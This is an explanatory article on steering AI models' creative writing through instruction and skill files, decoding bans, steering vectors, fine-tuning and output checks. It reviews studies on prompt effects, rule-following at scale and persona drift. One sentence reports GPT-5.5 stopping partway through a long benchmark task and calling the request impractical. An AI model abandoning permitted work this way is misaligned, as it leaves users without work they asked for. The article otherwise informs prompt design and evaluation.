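# Steering an AI model's creative output with written instructions, compared with code, tools and fine-tuning

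## Instruction files and the other ways to shape a model's output

A language model is a program that writes text one word at a time. Most people ask a model for the kind of text they want in plain language, with instructions such as "keep the sentences short", "use British spelling" or "never open with a question". An *instruction file* is a set of these instructions that someone writes in advance and the model reads before it starts work. Companies use instruction files to give a support assistant a house tone. Novelists use them to keep clichés out of drafts, and designers use them for web pages and slides, which current models can produce as code.

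Besides writing instructions, a programmer can block words while the model is writing, or check the finished text and send it back for revision. Someone with access to the model's internals can push its computations in a chosen direction, or train it further. These methods differ considerably in the resources they require and in how reliably they control the output, and most of the differences come from how a model picks a word.

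### How a model picks the next word

At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every item in its vocabulary. The items are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, though whole words are easier to follow. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(s(w) / T) / Σ exp(s(v) / T)

Here s(w) is the score of word w, the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature, normally 1. In a step called *sampling*, the software draws one word at random according to these probabilities. It then adds the word to the text and starts again.

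Suppose an author is tired of the word "whisper", and the model writing their story has got as far as "Her voice was a". In this invented example, the next word has only five candidates: "whisper" at 50%, "murmur" at 20%, "rasp" at 15%, "croak" at 10% and "thread" at 5%.

An instruction to avoid the word "whisper" works because it becomes part of the text so far. The model computes its scores from the instruction and the story together, which lowers the score for "whisper". Nothing else enforces the rule. Suppose the probability of "whisper" at a given place falls from 50% to 8%. That large drop is enough for a single sentence, but a long story might reach twenty such places. If each is an independent draw, the chance of avoiding the word at all twenty is 0.92 to the power of 20, or about 19%, so about four stories in five would still contain it. The draws are not really independent, because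 once "whisper" appears, the model computes its next scores from that too, and similar wording can become more likely.

Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer, and may check a rule there. This can make them break the rule less often, but the reasoning is also sampled, so the check can fail too.

*Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025), from Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, attributes dull web pages to "distributional convergence", in which safe choices dominate the training data and a model without direction samples from them. This account fits prose just as well, and would explain why "whisper" starts so high. In prose, the result is the *stock phrase*, a wording that a model uses far more often than people do and that many readers call slop.

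### System prompts and skill files

Instruction files come in two main kinds. A *system prompt* is text that a company or developer places before every conversation to set how the model behaves. Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts for its consumer Claude apps, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted with approval. The page for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 has an original prompt from October 2025 and a revised one from January 2026, so Anthropic changed the instructions for a model already in use by editing a document.

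The drawback of a system prompt is that every request includes all of it. The model gets guidance on typography even when the user wants help with a spreadsheet, and Anthropic warns that giving a model too much text can make its work worse.

A *skill file* avoids this. It is a document, usually named SKILL.md, that an *agent* (a model that works in steps and can read files, run code and use other tools) can open when a task seems to need it. Anthropic devised the format and later released it as an open standard, Agent Skills, which a growing number of other products have adopted. The file sits in a folder, alone or with scripts, templates and reference documents. It starts with a short header, which must give a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, followed by the instructions.

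Loading happens in stages, with token costs that the company lists in Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation:

- At startup, the software copies only the name and description of each installed skill into the system prompt. This takes about 100 tokens per skill.
- When a request seems to match a description, the agent runs a command that reads the body of SKILL.md into its working text. The body should stay under 5,000 tokens.
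- The agent opens any further files only if the task needs them. Scripts can run without their code ever entering the text; only their output does.

In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a summary of a PDF. The agent reads the PDF skill but not the separate guide to filling in forms, because there is no form to fill in.

The second stage is the weak point. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the model loads the body of a skill if it thinks the skill is relevant. The model samples that judgement like the rest of its output, and bases it on a sentence or two of description. If the description is vague, the model may never load even an excellent style guide.

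Public skill files tend to be short. For *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 138,133 distinct public SKILL.md files from 20,556 code repositories and found a median body length of 687 words. Most of the files concern software work such as debugging and documentation, so they are only a rough guide to how people write skills for prose or design.

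### Where the other methods act

Every other method acts at a different point between the model's weights (the billions of numbers set by training) and the finished page. The table applies each one to the same unwanted word. The temperature and ban rows are calculated from the first row. The figures for the instruction, the steering vector and fine-tuning are made up to show the typical pattern of the effect.

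| Chance of each next word, in % | whisper | murmur | rasp | croak | thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 50 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction to avoid "whisper" | 8 | 37 | 28 | 18 | 9 |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 77 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Ban in code | 0 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Steering vector away from hushed prose | 25 | 10 | 35 | 25 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning on plainer stories | 4 | 21 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
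| Checking script, first draft | 50 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

*Decoding-time control* is code that changes which words the model may pick while it is writing. The simplest version sets the probability of each listed word to zero and shares out the remainder. It is the only one of these methods that gives a hard guarantee during writing, but the guarantee covers only the listed words. A ban on "whisper" doesn't block "whispered" or "hushed" unless they are listed too, and it still applies in a scene where a character must whisper. The ban also doesn't make the prose fresh. Over twenty places, a model that would have used "whisper" ten times might use "murmur" eight times instead. Instructions have the same problem. Anthropic found that Claude, when steered away from the usual web fonts, tended to settle on another common one.

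The ordinary sampling settings also shape output, but they mostly reduce variety. Lowering the temperature makes likely words likelier, so "whisper" climbs to 77%. A setting called top_p keeps only the most probable words up to a chosen total probability, while top_k keeps a fixed number of the most probable words. Both cut the unusual options first. Raising the temperature above 1 would increase variety, at some risk to coherence, but AWS's *Request and Response* documentation gives a maximum of 1 for the Claude models that accept the setting.

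A *steering vector* acts further inside the model, on its activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text as the model works. A researcher runs the model on two sets of passages, hushed and plain, and subtracts the hushed set's average activations from the plain set's. The difference is a direction, v, which the researcher's code adds at some strength a as the model writes, so that activations h become h + a·v. In the table, "murmur" falls along with "whisper", though nobody listed it, because both carry the hushed quality that the vector reduces. Finding the right strength takes trial and error, and too much ruins the text.

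*Fine-tuning* is further training on chosen examples, which changes the model's weights. The training software gives the model a passage of the desired prose, measures the probability the model assigned to each actual next word, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. After enough passages, the model keeps the new habits without an instruction. It can still depart from them, and "whisper" keeps its 4% probability. *LoRA* is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. A 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights contains nearly 16.8 million numbers. A typical add-on for it is the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, so only 131,072 numbers need training, under 1% of the original number.

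Checking acts on the model's output and doesn't change the probabilities that produced it. A script can search for "whisper" and reject any draft that contains it. On the twenty-place story, the script alone would be impractical because only about one draft in a million would pass. With the written instruction added, about one draft in five passes, which is practical, and asking the model to rewrite only the offending sentences takes even less computation. An *evaluator* is a second model or program that inspects a finished output and returns criticism. An evaluator that is a model can also flag "her words were barely audible", which no word list would catch, but it can miss problems or report ones that don't exist. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that separate checking agents with a fresh context tend to do better than a model criticising its own work.

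A skill folder can combine prose instructions with a script, and Anthropic recommends instructions for flexible guidance and code for reliability. This advice is sound, but while the script gives the same result every time it runs, Anthropic lets the agent decide whether to run it. A developer who needs a check to happen every time should put it in a program that runs after the agent has finished.

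### What each method needs

*From Instruction to Output* (Zaib and Alhazmi, 2026), a survey of research on prompting, places prompts in the middle of the range of methods. It reports that fine-tuning gives more consistent results but needs more computation and data, while decoding-time control can handle particular words and lengths but has little control over tone or how a piece unfolds. Prompts take few resources, are quick to change and can shape many aspects of the output. This ranking is based on studies of older models, but it seems right as a first guess. The entries below are rough orders of magnitude.

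| Method | Access | Data | Money | Time to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Ordinary use | None | A little per request | Minutes |
| Decoding-time control | Next-word probabilities | A word list or rule | Very little | Minutes |
| Checking script | Finished output | A word list or rule | Almost none | Minutes |
| Model as evaluator | Finished output | Written criteria | Extra model calls | Minutes |
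| Steering vector | Weights and activations | Contrasting passages | Modest computing | Hours |
| LoRA | Weights, or a training service | Hundreds of examples or more | Some computing | Hours to days |
| Full fine-tuning | Weights, or a training service | Often thousands of examples | The most computing | Days or longer |

For many users, the choice of method now depends on which controls they can access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top_p and top_k when using Claude Fable 5.2, one of the company's newest models. The service also rejects *prefilling*, in which a developer writes the first words of the answer for the model to continue. Anthropic suggests using an instruction in the system prompt instead. Developers can usually still require an answer to fit a fixed data format, which determines its structure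 but not its wording.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is also phasing out self-serve fine-tuning of its models. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model this way lost the option on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models, so a publisher that trained its house style into one will need another way to produce that style.

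People can still use steering vectors, word bans and LoRA on models whose makers release the weights. Most outside users of the leading closed models have little besides written instructions and checks on the output.

Instructions are cheap. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, reading a skill body of the full 5,000 tokens costs 4 cents, or about a tenth of a cent if the service has cached the text.

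### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who call an instruction file reliable may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

A model always reads its system prompt, but whether it reads a skill file depends on the file's description. Zhang and colleagues found that 52.3% of public skills lack any guidance on when to use them. To test whether this matters, they ran a keyword search over the descriptions of 20,000 skills, with queries built from each skill's repository metadata. The right skill ranked first 88.5% of the time when its description and other routing details were sound, and 82.6% when they had defects. The gap of about six points is modest, and it comes from a search engine. Agents choose with a language model, which might pick the right skill despite a clumsy description.

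The usual measure of whether an output follows its instructions is *adherence*, the share of applicable instructions that it obeys. A rule about dialogue, for example, should not count in a piece without any. Instructions can also conflict. Zaib and Alhazmi report that when a prompt sets formality, sentiment and persona together, the output often achieves one at the expense of the others.

A model can follow an instruction perfectly, such as a ban on adjectives, and still write lifeless prose. Anthropic warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its output. Other instructions seem to have no effect. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes how Anthropic cut more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.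 Those tests would not detect a change in prose style, so the result is limited evidence about instructions for creative writing.

A result may not repeat across samples of the same request, across tasks, or across models. Demonstrations are weak evidence of consistency across samples, because a model that follows an instruction 92% of the time still produces ten clean outputs in a row 43% of the time. Results can also change between models. According to Anthropic's migration guide, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stops Claude Fable 5.1 from reasoning first, but it does not do so on Fable 5.2, the next version, at medium effort or above. Anthropic therefore advises authors to test a skill on every model they plan to use. In creative work, repetition can also be a fault, as when every story opens on the same rainy street.

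The rate at which an agent opens a style guide and the rate at which it then follows a rule in it multiply. If an agent opens the guide on 70% of relevant tasks and then follows a given rule 90% of the time, it both reads and follows that rule on 63% of those tasks.

### How people measure creative quality

A script can count how often the word "whisper" appears in a story, but judging whether the story is good takes a reader. Researchers rely on several imperfect substitutes for the reader they care about. They mostly ask these substitutes either to score a piece or to compare two side by side, then report how often one is preferred, where 50% means no preference.

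Expert readers, such as editors, novelists and designers, notice structure and borrowed effects that others miss. They are expensive to hire, so studies use few of them and give them few texts. They also disagree with one another about taste, and knowing or guessing which text a machine wrote can affect their judgment.

Lay readers are easier to recruit and closer to the eventual audience. But they often read quickly for a small fee, and they may reward smooth, familiar writing. A stock phrase does little harm the first time someone reads it, and a reader who sees only one story can't tell that the model has written the same one many times. Zaib and Alhazmi list bias, inconsistency, cost and slowness as general problems with human ratings.

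A *model judge* is a language model that scores outputs in place of people. It can score thousands of texts in an afternoon, and Zaib and Alhazmi cite work in which GPT-4's scores tracked expert judgements well. They also warn that a judge may share the biases of the model under test, that text can be written to fool it, and that evaluation risks becoming circular when the same family of models both writes and scores the text. Circularity is especially bad when judging style, because a judge that would itself have written "whisper" is unlikely to mark the word down.

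Diversity scores measure *stylistic diversity*, or how much outputs differ in style across repeated or related requests. One score divides the number of different two-word sequences in a set of texts by the total number of such sequences. Another converts each text into a list of numbers and averages the distance between every pair of lists. The first score falls as texts get longer, whatever their style, so it is only useful for comparing texts of similar length. The second often depends more on subject than on style, so two stories about lighthouses may score as similar even if their styles are very different. Neither score measures quality, and a page of random words would score very high on the first.

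## How much of a creative answer depends on the prompt

Two answers to the same creative request can differ because of a change in the prompt, a change of model, or randomness in how the model picks words. A person who edits an instruction file and prefers the next output usually credits the edit. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured how much each factor contributes.

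### Ten prompts about a plastic bottle

The researchers used the Alternate Uses Task, a standard psychological test of creativity that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object. Their only object was a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and sent each one 100 times to each of twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. They collected all 12,000 answers in December 2025 at the providers' default settings. Each answer was a list, and the lists contained about 567,000 ideas in total.

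An automatic scorer rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and each answer's score was the average of its ideas' ratings. The researchers also counted the ideas, though no prompt asked for a particular number. The table gives averages across the twelve models.

| Prompt | Originality | Ideas per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request (baseline) | 3.49 | 57.6 |
| One worked example | 3.48 | 49.5 |
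| "Think across domains", be bold and weird | 3.88 | 55.4 |
| Avoid generic ideas and repeated themes | 3.81 | 24.3 |
| Think step by step first | 3.46 | 61.3 |
| Creative persona | 3.89 | 20.5 |
| Reworded request | 3.63 | 62.5 |
| One sentence per idea, no titles or colons | 3.51 | 46.3 |
| Same information in another order | 3.59 | 55.0 |
| Request full of typing errors | 3.48 | 55.6 |

Three prompts raised originality by 0.3 to 0.4 points, a large gain given that repeated answers from one model to one prompt typically varied by only about 0.1. Typing errors did not lower the average score, and neither the worked example nor the step-by-step instruction improved it, although both are among the most common pieces of prompting advice.

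### Dividing up the variance

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. To divide it up, the researchers treated each answer's score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + interaction + remainder

The model effect is how far a model tends to be above or below the average across prompts, and the prompt effect is how far a prompt tends to be above or below the average across models. The interaction is the extra gain or loss from a particular pairing of model and prompt. The remainder is the variation when the same model gets the same prompt again. The researchers estimated how much each term varies and divided each estimate by the total.

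| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Interaction of the two | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The choice among these ten prompts affected originality almost as much as the choice among these twelve models. The number of ideas depended mostly on the model and on chance.

A prompt can greatly change how many ideas a model produces, even though prompts explained only 4.22% of the variation in that number. The persona prompt cut the average list from 57.6 ideas to 20.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 44.9 to 15.0. Haase and colleagues conclude from the 4.22% that prompts have little effect on the number of ideas, but the share is small because the number also varied widely between models and between answers from the same model. GPT 5.1 averaged 153 ideas an answer and Mistral Nemo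 11, and GPT 5.1's baseline lists had a standard deviation of 132.

The 36.43% needs similar care because it depends on which prompts were in the experiment. Without the three that worked, the prompts' share would have been far smaller. The published margin of error, 35.82% to 37.14%, comes from resampling answers within the same prompts and models, so it covers only random variation between runs. The prompts were mostly about which ideas to look for, and the result is about the originality of ideas, so it may not apply to prose style.

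Repeated sampling probably matters more in ordinary creative work than its 10.56% suggests. Each score in the experiment averaged a list of about 48 ideas, which smooths out good and bad luck, but someone who asks for one story gets a single result. An earlier paper, *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025), found that one model with one prompt could produce anything from below-average to original work.

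### A persona that suits some models

The persona prompt, which opened with "You are the most creative person on the planet," raised Grok 4.1's score from 3.52 to 4.39 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 3.50 to 4.26. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose less, from 3.39 to 3.51.

Grok averaged 3.72 over all ten prompts, the persona prompt averaged 3.89 over all twelve models, and the overall average was 3.62. If the model and prompt effects simply added up, Grok with the persona prompt would have scored 3.72 + 3.89 − 3.62 = 3.99, but it scored 0.40 higher. The same calculation gives 3.72 for Llama, which scored 0.21 lower. The interaction term captures these differences.

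Haase and colleagues suggest that the persona brings out a hidden ability in models that are good at role-play, but their results don't fit this explanation neatly. Gemma 3 27B, one of the smaller models, gained 0.54, while the much larger Qwen 3 235B gained 0.11, slightly less than Llama. The persona was the best prompt for only five of the twelve models. "Think across domains" was best for another five, and the instruction to avoid generic ideas was best for the remaining two. Grok ranked first of all the models with the persona but eleventh with the step-by-step prompt. An author who perfects a persona on Grok and then uses it with Qwen would lose most of the benefit.

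Later experiments are relevant to parts of this result, but they do not repeat the variance split on newer models. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 prompts on 81 design problems, running each combination three times on five models of about the same age or older. Some prompts took the model through elaborate methods that human designers use. Short prompts that asked for "wild, futuristic, or playful directions" tended to produce more novel ideas, but the improvement was moderate. Ideas from different models still resembled one another and leaned strongly towards digital technology.

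Prompting a model for originality can make its answers less useful. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the same kind of alternate-uses task with randomly chosen personas, each a short description of a person. Originality, measured as distance from common uses, rose 10.2%, and usefulness barely changed. A prompt designed to draw out creative uses raised originality by 59%. When a set of personas chosen to differ widely from one another was added to that prompt, usefulness was 3.38, against 4.30 for the plain request. Moon and colleagues report that adding the personas did not lower usefulness. The plastic-bottle experiment scored only originality, so its persona prompt may also have made answers less useful.

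### Obeying the rule about colons

Without instructions about format, several of the models tend to write an idea as a short title, a colon and an explanation. One of the ten prompts asked for a single sentence per idea with "no titles or colons", and 99.99% of the ideas written in response contained no colon.

The models also began to repeat one another. The share of ideas that appeared only once in the collection was 5.9 percentage points lower than with the baseline prompt, and some common ideas, such as building a miniature greenhouse, appeared more than 100 times in identical words. Haase and colleagues argue that when the models lost their usual sentence patterns, they also lost some of the ideas that went with those patterns.

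Average originality was 3.51 with the colon ban and 3.49 for the baseline, although Gemini 3 Pro, which uses colons heavily, dropped from 4.03 to 3.82. The average list got shorter because of only four models, while six wrote longer lists. The main harm was that ideas were repeated more often, but some of that increase may come from how the researchers counted duplicates. They treated two ideas as the same only if the text matched after light cleaning. "Mini greenhouse: protects seedlings" and "Seedling dome: keeps young plants warm" therefore count as two unique ideas, while two models that each write one plain sentence about a greenhouse can easily match word for word. Besides banning colons, the prompt also dropped the baseline's request for a short description. The researchers report lower diversity of meaning too, which suggests that the loss of variety is partly real.

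*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) found a larger loss of quality when it banned commas, colons, bullet points and similar features in answers to 40 requests for explanations, advice and analysis. The models obeyed most of the bans more than 90% of the time, but the quality of their answers fell sharply even when they obeyed. The models were mostly small and are now old, so current ones may do better.

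Similarly, a story can include the required phrase, twist and ending and still not hang together. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) had models write each story twice, with the same brief delivered in two different ways. Model judges scored adherence to the brief separately from five aspects of writing quality. In 180 pairs, both versions met the same share of the requirements, but one delivery method still scored 0.24 points higher on a five-point scale for structure and coherence.

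A script that checks for colons would have given the plastic-bottle answers nearly full marks. Anyone who tests a formatting rule therefore also needs to check whether the work is still good and whether repeated outputs have started to look alike.

### Detail about content

The prompts so far were instructions on how to approach a task. Another way to improve a piece of writing is to put more of its content in the prompt. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, took 50 passages by award-winning authors and wrote two prompts for each. The short prompt, about 30 words, gave only the situation, such as a family Christmas with grief and a new stepfamily in the background. The long prompt, 150 to 200 words, described the content of the passage in detail.

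With short prompts, the models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 out of 10. With long prompts, the newest models of early 2025 (GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) reached about 7.0. Creative-writing master's students working from the same detailed content had a median of 8.6, and the original authors scored 8.9.

These scores came from a model that the researchers had trained on AI-written paragraphs and versions edited by creative-writing students. The training data also included paragraphs by prize-winning authors, all labelled 10, and published student work, labelled 7.5. These labels build in some of the gap between the human and AI scores. This is less of a problem when comparing the same model with short and long prompts, but the scorer is imprecise there too. In a separate test with nine professional writers, an individual writer agreed with the scorer only 55% of the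 time when two texts scored within half a point of each other, and 80% when the gap was above three points.

The output also improved because much of the creative work was already in the detailed prompt. The prompt was often half to three-quarters as long as the requested passage, and its content came from an excellent writer.

This matters for instruction files because they usually set the style, while the brief for each piece sets the content. Content instructions cover what happens, such as the daughter inventing an excuse to stay behind, and style instructions cover how to tell it, such as using short sentences and leaving emotions unexplained. People write a style guide before they know what the next story will be about, so it can include plenty of style but little of any one story's content. The result from Chakrabarty and colleagues is therefore a good reason to write a fuller brief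 for each piece, but it isn't evidence that a longer style guide improves the prose.

Adding content can even make the style worse. *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026) describes a system that adds detail about the characters before expanding an outline into a story. Three raters with creative-writing experience compared its stories with ones that a model wrote directly from the same outlines. Across 90 judgments, they preferred the detailed stories 73.3% of the time overall and 84.4% of the time for characterisation. But they found some of the detailed stories overwritten, and praised the plainer versions for cleaner sentences and better pacing.

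Changing the content cue each time also adds variety, which a fixed file has trouble providing. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write short, new guidance for every answer. For a request to describe a time traveller's first impression, one example was to focus on a single object that should not exist in that era. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged only 2.8 distinct answers in 64 attempts at the same request, but 28.5 with new guidance for each attempt. A model judge's quality score also rose, from 90.2 to 94.3. Three other models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, improved too, and gains in distinct answers across the four ranged from 4.5 to 10 times.

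On the open model used for training, the guidance changed the usual writing style less than did two methods that trained the writing model directly, so its main effect was on what the answers were about. Unlike a static style guide, however, the guidance was different for each attempt. An author who wants this kind of variety could have a script insert a different starting point into each request.

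### Testing a file on one sample

The number of answers needed to compare two prompts depends on the size of the effect. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the persona raised the score by 0.76 points, while repeated answers to either prompt varied by about 0.1, so one answer to each prompt would almost always show the difference. With Llama 3.3 70B, the gain was 0.12 points and the standard deviations were 0.07 and 0.14. If the scores follow a bell curve, comparing one answer from each prompt would identify the wrong prompt as better about 22% of the time. Averaging ten answers from each would reduce that risk to below 1%.

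Most edits to an instruction file are probably closer to the Llama case. An author rewords a sentence, moves a paragraph or adds an example, and such changes did little or nothing in the plastic-bottle experiment. A single story is also a noisier measurement than a list of 48 ideas.

Haase and colleagues found that averages settle after fairly few samples, but they recommend at least 50 to measure the full spread or the chance of an exceptional answer. Even 50 is too few to catch rare answers reliably, since an answer that turns up once in a hundred attempts has about a 60% chance of not appearing. This also applies to rare embarrassing failures, which a company may care about more.

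*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, points out that agreement between repeated runs of one prompt on one model applies only to that prompt and that model. Likewise, a style guide that works well on one test story may not work well on other tasks. For a test of 60 outputs, it makes more sense to use ten varied tasks than to repeat one, generating three outputs with the guide and three without it for each task. Someone can then read them in mixed order without knowing which ones used the guide.

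A bad story may also be bad luck, and Haase and colleagues suggest that a dissatisfied user might generate another before rewriting the prompt. Someone who adds a new rule after every bad output will often see the next one improve by chance, keep the rule, and end up with a long file of instructions that never had any effect.

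## What happens as rules multiply and conversations lengthen

Adding a rule to an instruction file after every bad output can make the whole file less effective, because the new rules compete with the old ones. A long conversation has a similar effect, since the instructions at the start become a smaller and more distant part of what the model reads.

### Five hundred keywords in one report

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) measured the first effect with a benchmark called IFScale. Models had to write a business report while following a list of rules, each of which required one exact word. The words came from a vocabulary of 500 extracted from companies' filings with the US financial regulator. The lists ranged from 10 to 500 rules in steps of 10, and each of 20 models wrote five reports at every step. A script checked which words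 appeared. The table gives the percentage of required words that each of six models included.

| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 98.0 | 94.4 | 77.2 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
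| Llama 4 Scout | 100 | 54.4 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |

The decline took three shapes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which reason before they answer, were nearly perfect up to 150 required words or more and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more steadily. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout missed most of the words early and then levelled off at a low score. When models failed, they usually left a word out; less often, they used a variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability".

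The researchers looked for a bias towards earlier rules by dividing the error rate in the last third of each list by the error rate in the first third. Short lists showed almost no bias. For most models, the ratio peaked on lists of around 150 to 200 words, then fell towards 1.0 to 1.5 on the longest lists, where models missed words throughout.

Not every model follows the early rules better, though. At 100 words the ratio was 3.37 for GPT-4.1 mini but 0.51 for Claude Sonnet 4, which missed more of the early words. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found a similar split with different prompts. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed earlier rules more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models did better on later ones. Whether to put the most important rules first therefore depends on the model.

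### How far newer models have moved the limit

Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a rerun of IFScale in May 2026. Arize sells tools for monitoring AI applications. Three of the original models produced much the same curves as before, which makes the comparison with newer models fair. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half at 2,000.

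Some of the failures were also new. On the longest lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical.

Arize argues that skill files no longer need to be short, but acknowledges that its test is only a proxy for other kinds of instruction. It is an easy proxy, because a model has to use each required word only once, anywhere in the report, whereas "keep the sentences short" applies to every sentence. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words also still omits 50 of them.

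With mixed rules and a stricter measure, the limit is much lower. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and no exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better, with 31% at 40 rules and 2% at 80.

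More rules mean more chances to fail, but this explains only part of the drop. If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as well in a set of 40 as in a set of 10, and the rules were independent, about 77% of the 40-rule essays would have been perfect (0.938 to the power of 4). So each rule also became harder to follow as the number of rules grew. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) identifies tension between instructions as an important cause of this kind of decline. Dozens of required words in a short essay would create a lot of tension, because the model has to fit them all in without exceeding the word limit.

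Writing the rules in Markdown had no reliable advantage over plain text, and moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models at 160 rules, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5. Where the rules apply may matter more than their format or position. *LIFT* (2026) tested documents in which different sections had different rules. When the number of rules per section stayed the same, adding rules for other sections affected the strongest models only mildly, but smaller models kept getting worse. A long guide with a few rules for each part of a document may therefore work better than an equally long list that applies everywhere.

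Models also follow some types of rules better than others. *ComplexIF* (November 2026) is a benchmark that gives models many rules over several turns of conversation. They obeyed only 37.5% of the format rules that a program could check, but met 90.6% of looser requirements such as keeping a persona or staying within a scope. The second figure is encouraging for anyone who wants a general tone, though looser requirements are easier to pass and model judges can be generous. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with ten rules in which a model judge put the success rate at 65.7% and a program put it at 21.3%.

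### Fifty occasions to break one rule

Even a single rule can be hard to keep throughout a long text. Suppose a novelist bans adverbs after "said", the model obeys 98% of the time, and a chapter has 50 lines of dialogue where it could slip. If the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one slip is:

1 − 0.98^50 = 1 − 0.364 = 0.636

So about 64% of chapters would break the rule at least once. For 95% of chapters to have no violations, the model would have to follow the rule on about 99.9% of occasions.

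The same calculation applies to 50 separate outputs. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given one rule at a time, included a required keyword in 98% of its answers. A shop that used it to write 50 product descriptions would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one without the keyword. This assumes that the failures are independent, which is fairly reasonable here because the model writes each description without seeing the others.

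Within one text it is only an approximation, because some occasions are harder than others. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini lists of word-replacement rules to apply to meaningless text and scored each of 642,430 occasions separately. The chance of a correct replacement depended on the length of the text, the position of the word, the density of replacements, the number of rules and the rule's place in the list. One mistake can also make the next more likely, as with "whisper".

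At the same average rate, fewer texts contain a slip when slips cluster. Suppose the model slips on 0.5% of occasions in 80% of chapters, but keeps repeating a mistake in the other 20% and slips on 8%. The average is still 2%, but only about 37% of chapters contain a slip. In the extreme case, where each chapter is either entirely clean or wrong every time, the figure is 2%. If the slips were spread evenly, with one in each chapter, it would be 100%. The average rate therefore doesn't determine how many chapters will be clean, so anyone who needs that number has to count clean chapters.

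### Drift over a conversation

In a long conversation, a model can become less likely to obey an instruction with each reply, which researchers call drift. In an early measurement, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots with different instructions talk to each other (*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*). Models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds.

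Later models drift too. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, to seven models for conversations of more than 100 rounds. As the conversations went on, a model judge gave lower scores for the character's style, knowledge and consistency. The scores fell more when the user wanted practical help, such as a shortbread recipe, than when the user interviewed the character. On a personality test, the models' answers moved towards those they gave with no assigned character. The instructions were still in each model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once, because all the conversations fitted within it.

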